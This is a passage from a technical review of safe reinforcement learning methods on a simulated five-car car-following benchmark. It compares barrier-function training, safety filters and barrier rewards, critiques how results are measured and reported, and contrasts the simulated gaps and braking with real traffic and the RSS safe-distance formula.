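where $V$ is SAC's usual objective and the sum runs over the front gap, the rear gap and the stability condition. With λ = 10 alone, the pressure to reduce a shortfall is 10 per metre, however large the shortfall is. Adding the squared term with ρ = 100 raises the pressure to 13 per metre at a shortfall of 3 cm and to 40 at 30 cm.

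Each λ grows in proportion to the remaining shortfall, and each ρ grows by a fixed factor at every update. Since a shortfall is never negative, λ never falls. In PPO-Lagrangian, by contrast, λ falls once the cost is under budget, and the policy may then drift back towards violations.

BLAC also averages the shortfall across a batch of states, but unlike with a budget, a comfortable gap in one state can't offset a short one in another. No state contributes less than zero, so the average is zero only if every state in the batch meets the condition. The protection is still incomplete because training reduces the shortfall but may not eliminate it, the buffer contains only states the car has already visited, and the condition uses the Gaussian process's mean prediction without allowing for uncertainty.

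### When the target lies too close to car 5

If no action in some state can meet all the conditions, the shortfall never disappears, and the penalties grow without limit under the printed update rules. The target gap can cause this on the chain because it leaves only 3 m to 4 m behind the controlled car when car 5 is at its 13 m threshold.

*NLBAC* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2025), a journal article on the successor method, sets the required minimum gap at 2.5 m for its version of the task. If the same figure applies here, a car on target has 0.5 m to 1.5 m to spare behind it. If cars 3 and 5 come within 11.5 m of each other, the controlled car can't be in its target range and still have 2.5 m behind it. The stability condition then pulls it back towards car 5 while the barrier condition pushes it forward.

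BLAC has a backup controller for when the controlled car gets too close to car 5. A quadratic program takes over from the policy until the car has moved away. Its objective favours speeds close to a default and progress towards the target, subject to the barrier conditions with slack. For the chain of cars, Zhao and colleagues set the default speed to zero.

Zero is an odd default for a car with another car approaching from behind. With a minimum gap of 2.5 m, η = 0.1, steps of 0.02 seconds and no model error, suppose car 5 is 3 m behind and moving at 3 m/s. The barrier condition then requires the controlled car to move at 0.5 m/s or more. The default slows it to that speed, and the target term also slows it because the target lies further back. If the gap has already fallen to 2 m, the required speed is 5.5 m/s. Under the printed equations, the backup therefore quickly restores a gap that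 is too short, but lets a sufficient one shrink as fast as the barrier allows.

In the printed algorithm, the buffer stores only the steps the policy drove. This avoids the confusion between proposed and executed actions that affects learners behind a filter, but it also means the policy learns nothing from the steps the backup drove.

### Results on the 2023 chain

Over ten random seeds, Zhao and colleagues compared BLAC with five baselines: CPO, PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian, an earlier Lyapunov-based actor-critic called LAC, and BLAC without its stability condition. BLAC earned the highest reward and had far fewer violations than the baselines without barrier conditions. Violations per episode fell rapidly to zero for both BLAC and the variant without the stability condition, and did not fluctuate significantly afterward.

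BLAC's violation count was above zero at the start of training. A safety filter starts protecting a learner at the first step, whereas BLAC's policy first has to learn from falling short of the safety constraints. The experiment did not include a filtered learner, so the number of violations added by this early period is unknown.

The comparison also does not show how much of the improvement came from the training objective. CPO, LAC and the two Lagrangian algorithms had no model of the traffic, while BLAC had a nominal model and a backup controller that enforced the barrier conditions while the car was driving. The comparison did not include a version of BLAC without the backup controller, which would have separated the controller's effect from the effect of training.

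### Learning the traffic model from scratch

In the 2024 successor from Zhao and colleagues, a neural ordinary differential equation replaces the nominal model. Its inputs are the time, the ten positions and speeds, and the controlled car's acceleration. The program trains it on recorded stretches of driving by comparing predicted states with actual ones. Predicting only two steps ahead, the minimum for an acceleration to affect the gap, limits the build-up of prediction errors.

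A second policy now replaces the QP as the backup. It trains on the safety conditions but not the stability condition, and learns to maximise the reward the main policy can expect after the backup acts for one step. Unlike a QP, it can handle safety conditions of any shape, but it is also a neural network and gives no guarantee.

The 2024 experiment compared the new method with six baselines, using ten seeds: CPO, LAC, PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian, MBPPO-Lagrangian and SAC-RCBF. MBPPO-Lagrangian trains partly on runs simulated with a learned model, and SAC-RCBF is the filtered learner of Emam and colleagues. The new method had the highest reward throughout training. Its violations eventually fell to almost zero, while SAC-RCBF never had any. SAC-RCBF started with a good nominal model, whereas the new method had to learn how the other cars behave, including how they brake, while driving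 among them.

The journal article names the method NLBAC and gives figures for the same task. Reward and safety cost are averages over the last 50 of 200 episodes:

| Method | Traffic model | Reward | Safety cost | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLBAC | learned from scratch | 185.3 | 0.00 | 2 h 43 min |
| SAC-RCBF | nominal, corrected from data | 155.3 | 0.00 | 5 h 30 min |
| LAC | none | 38.2 | 137.5 | 49 min |
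| PPO-Lagrangian | none | 13.5 | 233.4 | 6 min |
| CPO | none | 1.8 | 63.2 | 7 min |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | none | 1.4 | 140.5 | 7 min |
| MBPPO-Lagrangian | learned | −0.2 | 295.5 | 1 h 13 min |

A step on target earns at most 2 points, so a reward of 185 means the car was on target for at least 93 steps per episode on average. The equivalent for SAC-RCBF is at least 78 steps. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the stability condition, which is plausible because SAC-RCBF learned about the target only from the reward. The result is therefore weak evidence that training for safety works better than filtering for safety. A comparison with a filtered learner that had the same stability condition would have been a better test.

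The two zeros in the safety column also don't show the main difference between these methods. They cover only the end of training, and NLBAC's safety violations happened earlier.

The safety cost evidently grows with the severity of each violation rather than just counting violations, since Zhao and colleagues attribute the very large values on some tasks to how severely the vehicle broke its position limits. How badly the expected-cost methods did also depends on their budgets. With a budget of 60, for instance, CPO's cost of 63.2 would be close to its target.

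Comparing the methods over equal numbers of episodes favours NLBAC, which does much more computation per episode. CPO could have run about 5,000 episodes in the time NLBAC took to run 200. Equal episode counts are the right comparison on a real road, where every episode carries a risk, but in a simulator it is fair to ask what CPO would have achieved with the same computing time. Zhao and colleagues attribute SAC-RCBF's long training time to its QP solver, which the chain does not need.

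Zhao and colleagues also tested the effect of the squared term by replacing the augmented Lagrangian with dual ascent, the usual method of adjusting λ without that term, and leaving everything else unchanged. Over fifteen seeds, dual ascent led to many more violations. The chain runs used a learning rate for λ that declined linearly, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that dual ascent might need more careful tuning.

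### Learning what counts as safe

All these methods require someone to write down the barrier function in advance. On the chain this is easy, but *NLBAC* also describes a version for tasks where it is not. The learner receives a signal of zero on every safe step and a negative number on every violation. A network estimates the discounted sum of future signals,

$$H(x) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \gamma^i\, b_i\Big],$$

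where $b_i$ is the signal $i$ steps later. $H$ is zero only in states from which the current policy will never commit a violation. A car 3 m behind its neighbour and closing at 20 m/s would have a negative $H$ before it had broken any rule about distance, so this function accounts for stopping distance in a way that a plain margin does not.

Zhao and colleagues prove that if each update keeps $H$ from getting worse, the set of safe states can only grow. The proof assumes that every update finds an action meeting the condition wherever one exists, which they concede gradient-based training usually cannot do. Another practical drawback is that the network can learn where the danger is only from violations. On a wheeled-robot task, the average safety cost over the last 50 episodes was 0.51 with a learned function and 0.00 with one written in advance. They did not run the learned version on the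 chain.

### Putting the barrier condition in the reward

A simpler option is to reduce the reward whenever an action breaks the barrier condition. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) found few methods that build Lyapunov and barrier functions into the reward. In *Beyond Safety Filtering*, Xu and Alrifaee (2026) tried a barrier reward on a simulated four-way intersection, where small model vehicles with a top speed of 1 m/s turn left, turn right or go straight.

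At each step, the program inserts the vehicles' chosen actions into the barrier condition and computes its value ψ, which is negative if the actions break the condition. The penalty is

$$-\min\left\{\max\left\{-\frac{\psi}{\psi_{th}},\,0\right\},\,1\right\}.$$

With a threshold $\psi_{th}$ of 0.2, a value of −0.05 receives a penalty of 0.25, and any value below −0.2 receives a penalty of 1. Xu and Alrifaee average the penalties over the other vehicles, then combine that average with the penalties for the two road edges.

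A penalty in the training objective can give the learner information that a filter hides, namely how far a proposed acceleration exceeds the safe limit. In the earlier example with an upper limit of −0.5 m/s², a penalty based on the barrier condition would reflect a shortfall of 1.5 for a proposal of +1 and 2.5 for +2, so the learner could tell which was better. If the penalty were capped at a shortfall of 3, however, the learner could not distinguish +5 from +50, just as it cannot with a filter.

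Xu and Alrifaee compared their barrier reward with one that penalises short distances and one that penalises a short time-to-collision. They scored each policy over 60 seconds, adding a point for every vehicle that reached its exit, subtracting a point for every collision and making a small deduction for uncomfortable driving. Policies trained with the barrier reward averaged 7.2 across all the settings they tried, compared with −2.3 for the time-to-collision reward and −2.8 for the distance reward.

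Those averages depend on which settings the researchers chose to include. The two baselines have two safety settings each and the barrier reward has only one, so the baselines had more chances to score badly. At their best settings, the barrier reward scored 8.5, time-to-collision 7.7 and the other baseline 4.5. The barrier reward's advantage over time-to-collision is therefore fairly small for someone willing to tune the safety setting, but considerable otherwise. The score combines exits and collisions, so a higher score does not necessarily mean fewer crashes.

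### How much would a filter still have to do?

Xu and Alrifaee also measured how much their trained policies would rely on a filter. At every step, they solved the filter's optimisation problem and recorded the size of the correction, but let the vehicle carry out the policy's original action. Applying the correction could have made a poor policy look safe. For the best policy from each reward, the degree of correction was 1.3% with the barrier reward, 1.9% with the time-to-collision reward and 10.0% with the distance reward.

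The test somewhat favours the barrier reward, because the filter checks the same kind of condition that the policy was trained to meet. Even so, the time-to-collision reward came close without using a barrier function. At 1.3%, the filter would still have had something to correct.

Even a small rate of violations matters for a car. If a policy meets the safety condition on 99.9% of steps and its failures are independent, it has about an 18% chance of failing at least once in a 200-step episode. Many of these failures would be harmless, because the barrier condition is stricter than the minimum gap, but nothing would prevent the others. A filter prevents them as long as its model is accurate and its QP has a solution. Training doesn't guarantee that the policy will meet the condition at any particular step, even with a perfect model.

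A policy that has learned the safety condition needs fewer corrections while driving. Zhao and colleagues point out that repeated interventions by a filter can make a vehicle's motion jerky. A trained policy can start braking earlier, and without a filter or backup QP it has no optimisation problem to solve on the road. Xu and Alrifaee consider this saving in computation important for dense traffic at an intersection, because the filter has to handle many linked conditions at once. The saving is negligible on the car-following chain.

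Safety conditions that apply only during training also cannot adjust to later changes in the environment. Zhao and colleagues tested finished policies on the wheeled robot with a disturbance that mimics a slope, raising it to as much as nine times its training value. NLBAC and SAC-RCBF both kept violations at or near zero. The researchers did not repeat the test on the chain of cars, where the equivalent would be drivers who brake harder or later than those in training.

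A designer can build safety into the training objective and also filter actions in deployment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises that physical systems often need safeguards at both stages. Miao and colleagues' simulated robot drove poorly when they added the filter only after training. A policy trained on the barrier condition should have less to unlearn, since it already avoids most of the actions the filter would block. Xu and Alrifaee's test does not settle this, because their vehicles never carried out the corrected actions.

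## What do control effort and collision counts measure?

Tests on the five-car chain measure both a controller's safety and how well it drives. The safety measures are the smallest gap in an episode and the numbers of violations and collisions. The driving measures are the total reward and its main component, control effort, which is calculated as either squared acceleration or acceleration times speed. No one of these measures is very informative alone. A car that never accelerates or brakes has the best possible control effort, whether or not it crashes, while a car can keep both gaps wide by copying every small speed change of its neighbours, but this takes a great deal of control effort.

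### Gaps, violations and collisions

Cheng and colleagues plot the smallest gap in each training episode, with a line at their 2 m limit. This is the most informative of the safety measures because it shows how close the car came to a collision even when none occurred. But it records only a single instant, so an episode in which the gap falls to 1.9 m for a fiftieth of a second gets the same value as one in which it stays there for a minute. It also leaves out speed. A gap of 2.5 m is harmless if it is growing, but if it is closing at 15 m/s, the cars will collide in a sixth of a second unless that speed changes.

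Averaging the smallest gap over several runs can hide a crash. If the smallest gap is 6 m in one run and −1 m (a crash) in another, the average is 2.5 m, which is above the limit. A report therefore needs to give the lowest value among the runs next to the average.

If the smallest gap is just above the limit in episode after episode, the filter is probably controlling the car. Cheng and colleagues show a similar effect in their other task, which is to keep a pendulum within a range of angles. Under the first policy, the filter held the pendulum near the edge of the range, while the last policy brought it upright and needed no corrections. The pendulum stayed within the safe range in both runs, so counting violations could not distinguish the two policies.

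A violation count, as in the 2023 results of Zhao and colleagues, is the number of time steps with a violation, so it depends on step length. One second below the minimum gap counts as 50 violations with steps of 0.02 seconds but 10 with steps of 0.1 seconds. The count also treats a gap that is 1 cm too short the same as a collision. Counting the episodes with at least one violation removes most of the dependence on step length, and adding the total time below the minimum gap shows how long the violations lasted.

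Collisions are closest to what people care about, but the chain represents them crudely. The printed equations give the cars no length. If each position marks a front bumper, a follower hits a 4.5 m car at a gap of 4.5 m, which is more than either published minimum. The collision count makes sense only if the gap runs from bumper to bumper, which readers have to assume. The cars can also pass through each other, so one overlap might count as one collision or as hundreds. A bump at 1 m/s adds as much to the count as a crash at 20 m/s.

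### Low effort comes from using up space

Emam and colleagues define the reward as the negative squared acceleration, summed over the steps. Like the violation count, this sum depends on the step length. Multiplying each term by the step length removes this dependence. The effort figures below are calculated this way and have units of m²/s³.

Suppose cars 3 and 5 both slow from 30 to 20 m/s at 2 m/s², which takes five seconds. If the controlled car copies them, its control effort is 2² × 5 = 20 and its gaps don't change. If it brakes evenly over six seconds, it needs only 1.67 m/s², and its control effort falls to 16.7. In those six seconds, cars 3 and 5 travel 145 m and the controlled car travels 150 m, so it ends up 5 m closer to car 3.

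If a car cannot brake before its neighbours do, the way to use those 5 m with the least effort is to start braking at 2.2 m/s² and ease off steadily over nine seconds. This gives an effort of 14.8, which is lower than braking evenly would give. A car that anticipates the slowdown can reduce its effort to 11.1 by starting two seconds early and braking evenly for nine seconds. It drifts 5 m back towards car 5, then recovers the distance.

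The fuel measure of 2019, speed times positive acceleration command, ranks the same manoeuvres differently. The table gives it for identical movements under the 2019 drag, over the same eleven seconds in each case:

| How the controlled car slows down | Control effort (m²/s³) | 2019 fuel measure (m²/s²) | Room used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies its neighbours | 20.0 | 407 | none |
| Brakes evenly for 6 s | 16.7 | 430 | 5 m in front |
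| Brakes harder at first and eases off over 9 s | 14.8 | 428 | 5 m in front |
| Starts 2 s early and brakes evenly for 9 s | 11.1 | 400 | 5 m behind, then recovered |

Slowing evenly over six seconds takes 17% less control effort than copying the neighbours but uses 6% more fuel, because the car stays fast for longer and drag is greater at high speed. Drag is strong enough here that all four cars slow down just by easing off the accelerator, without braking. Most of the fuel goes to overcoming drag, which every controller in this traffic has to do, so large differences in driving style produce small differences in the score.

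Speed multiplied by commanded acceleration is the engine's power per kilogram of car, so it is a reasonable proxy for fuel use, though it ignores idling and changes in engine efficiency with load. Squared acceleration is a worse proxy for fuel use but a better one for comfort, because it also penalises braking, and it penalises hard acceleration and hard braking most heavily.

Neither measure penalises the car for using up spare distance until it reaches the limit. In the version of Emam and colleagues, if car 5 is 12 m behind car 3, the controlled car has 5 m to move in. To brake evenly for six seconds, it would have to begin exactly 3.5 m ahead of car 5 and finish exactly 3.5 m behind car 3. This scores better than staying in the middle, although any surprise at either end would cause a violation. Low control effort is therefore evidence of good driving only when considered alongside the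 gaps the car kept.

Total reward is even harder to interpret when it combines several quantities. Under the 2019 reward, an improvement of 200 points could come from using less fuel or from spending one fewer time step at a gap of 2.5 m. Reporting the fuel and gap terms separately would remove the ambiguity.

### When every learner has the same filter

The four learners that Emam and colleagues tested all used the same kind of filter and none had a violation, so the comparison ranks them only by how quickly they learned to drive with low control effort and how low that effort became.

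Zero violations would be stronger evidence for the filter if the traffic were shown to be dangerous without it. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of eight simulated robot tasks, included an ordinary learner that ignores safety costs. On two tasks at the easiest level, even this learner ended up within the safety limit, so those tasks could not distinguish the methods on safety. The equivalent check on the chain is a run without the filter in the same traffic. Cheng and colleagues included such runs, but Emam and colleagues did not. If the lead car followed the formula that Emam and colleagues printed, a car that started with enough space could have had zero violations with no filter and no policy.

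Records from the filter can distinguish between learners that all have a clean safety score. The useful records are how often the filter changed the command, by how much, and how often it used slack. If the corrections shrink during training, the policy itself has become safer. Xu and Alrifaee made this kind of measurement at their simulated intersection.

Studies should also report the filter's settings with their results. Training on the chain broke down at the lowest barrier gains that Miao and colleagues tried, so two studies could reach opposite conclusions about the same learner because they set the filter differently.

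### Two baselines that need no learning

A learner that beats other learners may still drive badly. Two simple controllers would show where its score lies between easy and perfect.

One is to hold the midpoint between cars 3 and 5. With $m = \tfrac12(s_3+s_5)$, the command is

$$u = \tfrac12(a_3+a_5) + k_1\,(m-s_4) + k_2\,(\dot m - v_4),$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are positive gains that pull the car back if it drifts. The controlled car observes all these quantities in the versions of 2019 and 2021, so the rule needs no model and no training.

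No controller can make the smaller of the two gaps larger than this rule does, because that gap can never exceed half the distance between cars 3 and 5. Once the car has settled at the midpoint, no other position would have avoided a violation, so the rule is a good test of whether the traffic makes violations unavoidable. But it may score poorly on control effort. In the slowdown above, the car copies its neighbours and scores 20, and when the scripted cars jitter at their braking thresholds, it reproduces half of every jolt. Leaving out the first term of the formula makes the ride smoother but the gaps less exact.

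The other baseline is the offline optimum, the lowest effort possible in a given run. A researcher records the paths of cars 3 and 5 for the whole episode and then solves

$$\min_{u}\sum_t u_t^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad s_{5,t}+3.5 \;\le\; s_{4,t} \;\le\; s_{3,t}-3.5,$$

with each position following from the earlier commands. For an episode of 200 steps, this convex program has only 200 unknowns.

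The optimum is calculated using future events, as in the example of the car that braked two seconds early, so a real controller may be unable to match it. The calculation also leaves out the filter's conditions, which are stricter than the minimum gap. With linear margins, those conditions are linear too, and the researcher can add them to the program. The difference between the optimal effort with and without them is the extra effort the filter requires, however good the policy is.

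An effort score is hard to judge without both baselines, which give it a scale. If the midpoint rule has an effort of 20, the optimum 10 and the learner 14, the learner has achieved 60% of the possible improvement over the midpoint rule.

The method suits the squared-acceleration reward best. The 2019 fuel term multiplies speed by acceleration, both of which depend on the unknown commands, so the problem is not convex and a solver may return a solution that is only locally best. The Oxford versions give an all-or-nothing bonus for being in the target range, which requires slower methods that search over yes-or-no choices.

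The five papers that define versions of the chain compare learned controllers with one another and include neither baseline. Emam and colleagues call model predictive control a reasonable alternative but did not run it on the chain. In 2023, Zhao and colleagues suggested that future work compare their controller with model-based optimal control.

The closest thing to the midpoint rule is in *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which trains a controller for the fourth of five cars on recorded traffic. It gives the learner a hand-written "control prior" that tries to stay as far as possible from both neighbours, accounting for speeds as well as positions. This prior is a bang-bang controller, which switches between extreme commands instead of adjusting them smoothly, and the paper calls it inefficient. It serves to guide the learner, not as a baseline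 that drives alone and gets its own score.

Another useful baseline is a policy that always outputs zero, with the filter switched on. It takes one line of code, and a learner that cannot beat it has learned nothing useful about the task.

### Lucky traffic

A learning curve can be misleading. DDPG-CBF earned high rewards early in training in 2019, which Cheng and colleagues attributed to noise that had slowed car 5. Cruising is a bad plan in most traffic, and the learner later gave it up. By their account, its rewards fell while its policy was improving.

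The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Cheng and colleagues describe such traffic as rare. If each trial had an independent one-in-ten chance of a slow rear driver, the first three trials would all have one only once in a thousand runs. The early trials may have shared their noise or starting positions, or cruising may work more often than Cheng and colleagues thought. Replaying the final policy in the traffic of the first few trials would have settled the question.

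A reward curve from training reflects changes in both the policy and the traffic. To separate them, a researcher can save the policy at intervals and test every saved copy on the same set of recorded traffic. The scripted cars ignore the controlled car, so every copy faces exactly the same traffic. For example, policy A might score −100, −400, −250 and −900 in four recordings, and policy B −90, −380, −240 and −870. B scores higher in every recording, but the difference between their averages, −412.5 and −395, would look like noise if the two had driven in different traffic.

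### Lucky seeds

The result of training also depends on the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. Cheng and colleagues do not say how many runs their curves are based on. Emam and colleagues, and Zhao and colleagues in 2023, used ten seeds for each method.

Tomilin and colleagues tested how the number of seeds affects results by training eight methods with 20 seeds on each of their eight easiest tasks. They computed a 95% confidence interval for the average final score and expressed half its width as a percentage of that average. This half-width was about 90% with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five, and adding more narrowed it only slightly. With ten seeds, it was about 5% on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree, so a narrow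 interval from a few seeds can be misleading.

Ten seeds is therefore a respectable number for the chain, but the average over them can still be misleading. The plain baseline of Emam and colleagues failed to learn a meaningful policy in several of its ten trials. If seven runs score −100 and three score −2,000, the average is −670, far from any run's score. Printing all ten scores would be clearer, as would giving the failure rate and the typical score of the successful runs. The failure rate would still be a rough estimate, because three failures in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

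The shaded bands around the curves also mean different things. Emam and colleagues shade two standard deviations, Zhao and colleagues shade one, and Tomilin and colleagues shade a 95% confidence interval for the average. If ten runs have a standard deviation of 10 points, these bands extend about 20, 10 and 7 points to each side. The first two show how much individual runs vary, while the third shows how precisely the experiment estimates the average. A reader who compares the bands by eye could mistake a wider type of band for a noisier method.

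### How much can zero violations rule out?

If a controller fails in a fraction $p$ of episodes, and episodes are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ of them is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the highest failure rate that the clean record leaves open at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Ten training runs of 200 episodes each give 2,000 episodes. If none of them fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.15%, or one episode in 667. A single failure would raise that upper limit to about 0.24%.

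Two thousand runs without a violation are not much evidence. Miao and colleagues' runs last 4 seconds at around 3 m/s, so 2,000 of them add up to a little over two hours and about 24 km of driving. Having no violations in that time is compatible with an underlying rate of one every 44 minutes.

For comparison, roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles of driving on American roads. By the same rule, a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse. Crashes are far more common than deaths, so the same test for crashes takes less driving. If human drivers crashed once every, say, 500,000 miles, 1.5 million miles without a crash would be enough. Both distances are far longer than any published experiment on the chain has covered, and a violation on the chain is much milder than a crash or a death.

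In simulation, though, running more episodes takes little time. The fastest tasks in Tomilin and colleagues' *CRAX* ran at around a million steps per second on a single graphics processor. At that speed, 3 million episodes of 200 steps would take ten minutes, and if none had a collision, the upper limit on the collision rate would fall to one in a million episodes. A filter with Gaussian processes would run more slowly, but the cars are much simpler than the robots in *CRAX*.

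The formula assumes that the episodes are independent trials of the same controller, which can fail to hold on the chain in several ways. During training, the policy changes from episode to episode, so 2,000 clean training episodes bound only the average failure rate across all those policies. Bounding the final policy's failure rate requires separate test episodes with learning switched off.

Episodes from the same training run also share whatever went right or wrong in that run, so each run counts only once when estimating whether a new run will be collision-free from start to finish. After ten collision-free runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. This figure comes from the exact formula because the 3/n approximation is too rough for ten runs.

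Finally, the episodes may hardly differ. Emam and colleagues use a fixed 10% disturbance with no randomness, and the lead car follows the same sine wave every time. Unless the starting positions vary, 2,000 episodes with a finished policy all have identical traffic and provide no more evidence than one.

### How general benchmarks report results

Tomilin and colleagues describe Safety-Gymnasium, a newer suite that follows OpenAI's Safety Gym, as the most widely used benchmark for this kind of continuous control. *OmniSafe* (2023), a library of safe learning algorithms, tabulates results on it, with reward and cost side by side for each task and the spread over runs for both. This is better than one combined score because readers can see when a method gains reward by breaking the rules.

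Readers must still weigh one measure against the other, and the ranking of methods depends on how they do it. Tomilin and colleagues tested methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. In each case, the winner was the method with the highest reward among those that stayed within the safety limit. PPO-Lagrangian was safe in 96% of the 24 cases but won only 2. P3O, which raises a penalty when the policy exceeds the limit, won 8 but was safe in only 71%.

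A final policy counts as "safe" there if its average cost over 128 test episodes is below 25. On most of these tasks, a policy can break the rules in every episode and still qualify. The chain has a stricter aim, since its filter is supposed to prevent every violation.

*CRAX* also includes a measure of safety during training, which the chain papers could adapt. If $\hat C(t)$ is the average cost per episode after $t$ training steps and $d$ is the limit, the measure is

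$$\frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\big(\hat C(t)-d,\;0\big)\,dt.$$

A value of 0.5 means that, averaged over training, the cost exceeded the limit by half the limit. In one task, where a humanoid robot runs under a speed limit, three of the four methods compared in this way broke the limit during training, which a table of final scores would not show because all four met it at the end. On the chain the limit is zero, so the formula would divide by zero, and the plain total of violations during training has to replace it.

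Tomilin and colleagues also show how much tuning can change a ranking. In a task where a robot pushes a block, they tightened one setting, the limit on how far each update can move the policy. The rewards of three methods rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which put them ahead of the previous leader. A study of the chain that tunes only its own method and runs the others on default settings could show a lead of that size even if its method is no better.

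*safe-control-gym* (2021), a suite with a pole balanced on a cart and two simplified quadrotors, compares reinforcement learning with traditional and learning-based control on performance, safety and the amount of data each method needs. It also supplies the equations of motion in symbolic form and can repeat the same disturbances for every method. The chain already offers both features, since its equations fit on half a page and its traffic can be replayed exactly. Running a conventional controller on it would therefore take little extra work.

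### What a report on the chain should contain

- The code of the environment, including the lead car's formula, the drivers' gains, the step and episode lengths, the starting positions, the noise and the minimum gap.
- The filter's gains and slack penalty, together with how often it changed the command, by how much, and how often it used slack.
- The number of episodes with a violation, the time spent below the minimum gap, and the smallest gap with the closing speed at that moment, for training and testing separately.
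- Control effort multiplied by the step length, and any fuel, closeness or target terms listed separately from it.
- Results in the same traffic for the midpoint rule, the offline optimum, a policy that always outputs zero behind the filter, and a learner with no filter.
- The final score of every training run, how much tuning each method received, and what the shaded bands mean.
- The number of test episodes with the policy held fixed, how their traffic differed, and the highest failure rate that the result leaves open.

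## How far is the chain from real traffic?

In the 2019 version of the chain, acceleration commands can reach 100 m/s² in either direction. Tyres on dry asphalt can slow a car at roughly 10 m/s², so the simulated cars can brake about ten times as hard as real ones. A simulated car at 30 m/s can stop in 0.3 seconds and 4.5 m, while a real car braking at 8 m/s² needs almost four seconds and 56 m.

The required gaps are just as far from normal driving. At 30 m/s, Cheng and colleagues' 2 m minimum gap is a time headway of 0.07 seconds, and Emam and colleagues' 3.5 m minimum is 0.12 seconds. The Oxford versions run at 3 m/s, about the speed of a jogger, so a 2.5 m gap is a more ordinary 0.8 seconds. But in the 2023 version the learner sets the speed directly, and going from 3 m/s to a standstill in one 0.02-second step amounts to braking at 150 m/s². The lead car also reverses in every cycle,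 unlike cars in congestion.

The cars have no length in the equations, so the gaps must be bumper-to-bumper distances. At car 5's braking threshold, the gap between cars 3 and 5 is 12 m. If that figure included car lengths, it would have to hold two 4.5 m cars and two 2 m clearances, or 13 m in all, and the controlled car would not fit. Measured from bumper to bumper, the 12 m is the sum of the clearances in front of and behind the controlled car, and the back of car 3 is 16.5 m ahead of the front of car 5.

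### How much room does a real car need?

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules that Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed in 2017. It includes a formula for the smallest safe distance behind another car. The formula assumes a worst case in which the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car takes a short time to respond, may be accelerating during that time, and then brakes less hard than the front car.

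Let the rear car travel at $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. During the response time $\rho$, the rear car accelerates at $a$. It covers $v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2$ and reaches a speed of $v_r + a\rho$. Braking from that speed at $b_r$ takes another $(v_r+a\rho)^2/2b_r$. The front car, braking at $b_f$, stops after $v_f^2/2b_f$. The rear car needs the difference between the two stopping distances:

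$$d_{min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right).$$

*Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification* (2022) gives the same formula. Its text describes $a$ as the front car's acceleration, but this must be a mistake, because the formula adds it to the rear car's speed.

Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s and the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during its response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 6 m/s². It covers 15.25 m before it brakes and 80.1 m while braking, and the front car covers 56.25 m. The safe distance is therefore 39 m, which is a headway of 1.3 seconds and almost twenty times the 2019 minimum.

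The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumptions, with both cars at 30 m/s | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| As in the example | 39 m |
| Both cars brake at 8 m/s² | 19 m |
| Response time of 1 second | 60 m |
| Slippery road, both braking rates cut to a quarter | 111 m |
| All accelerations 100 m/s², response time of 0.02 seconds | 1.2 m |

The last row uses the acceleration limit of the 2019 chain. With brakes that strong and a response within a fiftieth of a second, a 2 m gap between cars at the same speed is safe even by the RSS formula. The tiny gaps are therefore consistent with the impossible brakes, and correcting only one of them would make the task inconsistent.

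The slippery-road row illustrates a difficulty that *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) raises. A following distance that is safe on an icy hill is unacceptably long on a dry, flat road. The car has to detect which conditions it is in, and the formula keeps it safe only if the measurements are correct. Researchers still use and adapt RSS. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) counts two vehicles as dangerously close only when they are too close both along the road and sideways, so a car can drive alongside another in the next lane without breaking the rule.

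*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) explains that under RSS, a car at a safe distance may accelerate or brake freely within its limits, but a car that gets too close must carry out a prescribed evasive manoeuvre, called the proper response. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) notes that these responses can make the ride uncomfortable and use more fuel. A control barrier function with a low gain starts to restrict the car earlier than RSS does, so it can avoid some of the discomfort and extra fuel use.

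The two approaches also divide responsibility between drivers differently. RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes an accident, not that it is never in one. In a single lane, the rear car has to keep the safe distance, so the controlled car would be responsible for the gap to car 3, and car 5 for the gap to the controlled car. On the chain, the controlled car has to protect both gaps because car 5 ignores it.

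### What the controlled car never has to deal with

The learner receives the exact position, speed and acceleration of every car at every step. Cheng and colleagues describe the setting as wireless communication between vehicles, but their equations don't account for late or lost messages. Real measurements are also less exact. In *openACC*, Makridis, Mattas and colleagues (2020) recorded cars on Italian motorways with satellite receivers whose average position accuracy was better than 0.5 m, though reception deteriorated in tunnels. If two cars shared positions that were 0.5 m off in opposite directions, the gap calculated from them would be off by 1 m, half the 2019 minimum gap.

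Acceleration is harder to measure than position. The researchers had to smooth their speed data before the accelerations looked realistic, and smoothing delays a live signal. A safety filter on the chain depends on this measurement because its limit on the controlled car's acceleration changes with the acceleration of car 3. The filter also has data on the whole line, whereas the production systems that Makridis and colleagues tested could detect only one or two vehicles ahead.

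The simulated car also carries out each command immediately. A real engine or brake takes time to respond, and at a closing speed of 10 m/s, a half-second delay shortens the gap by 5 m, which is more than either minimum gap at 30 m/s.

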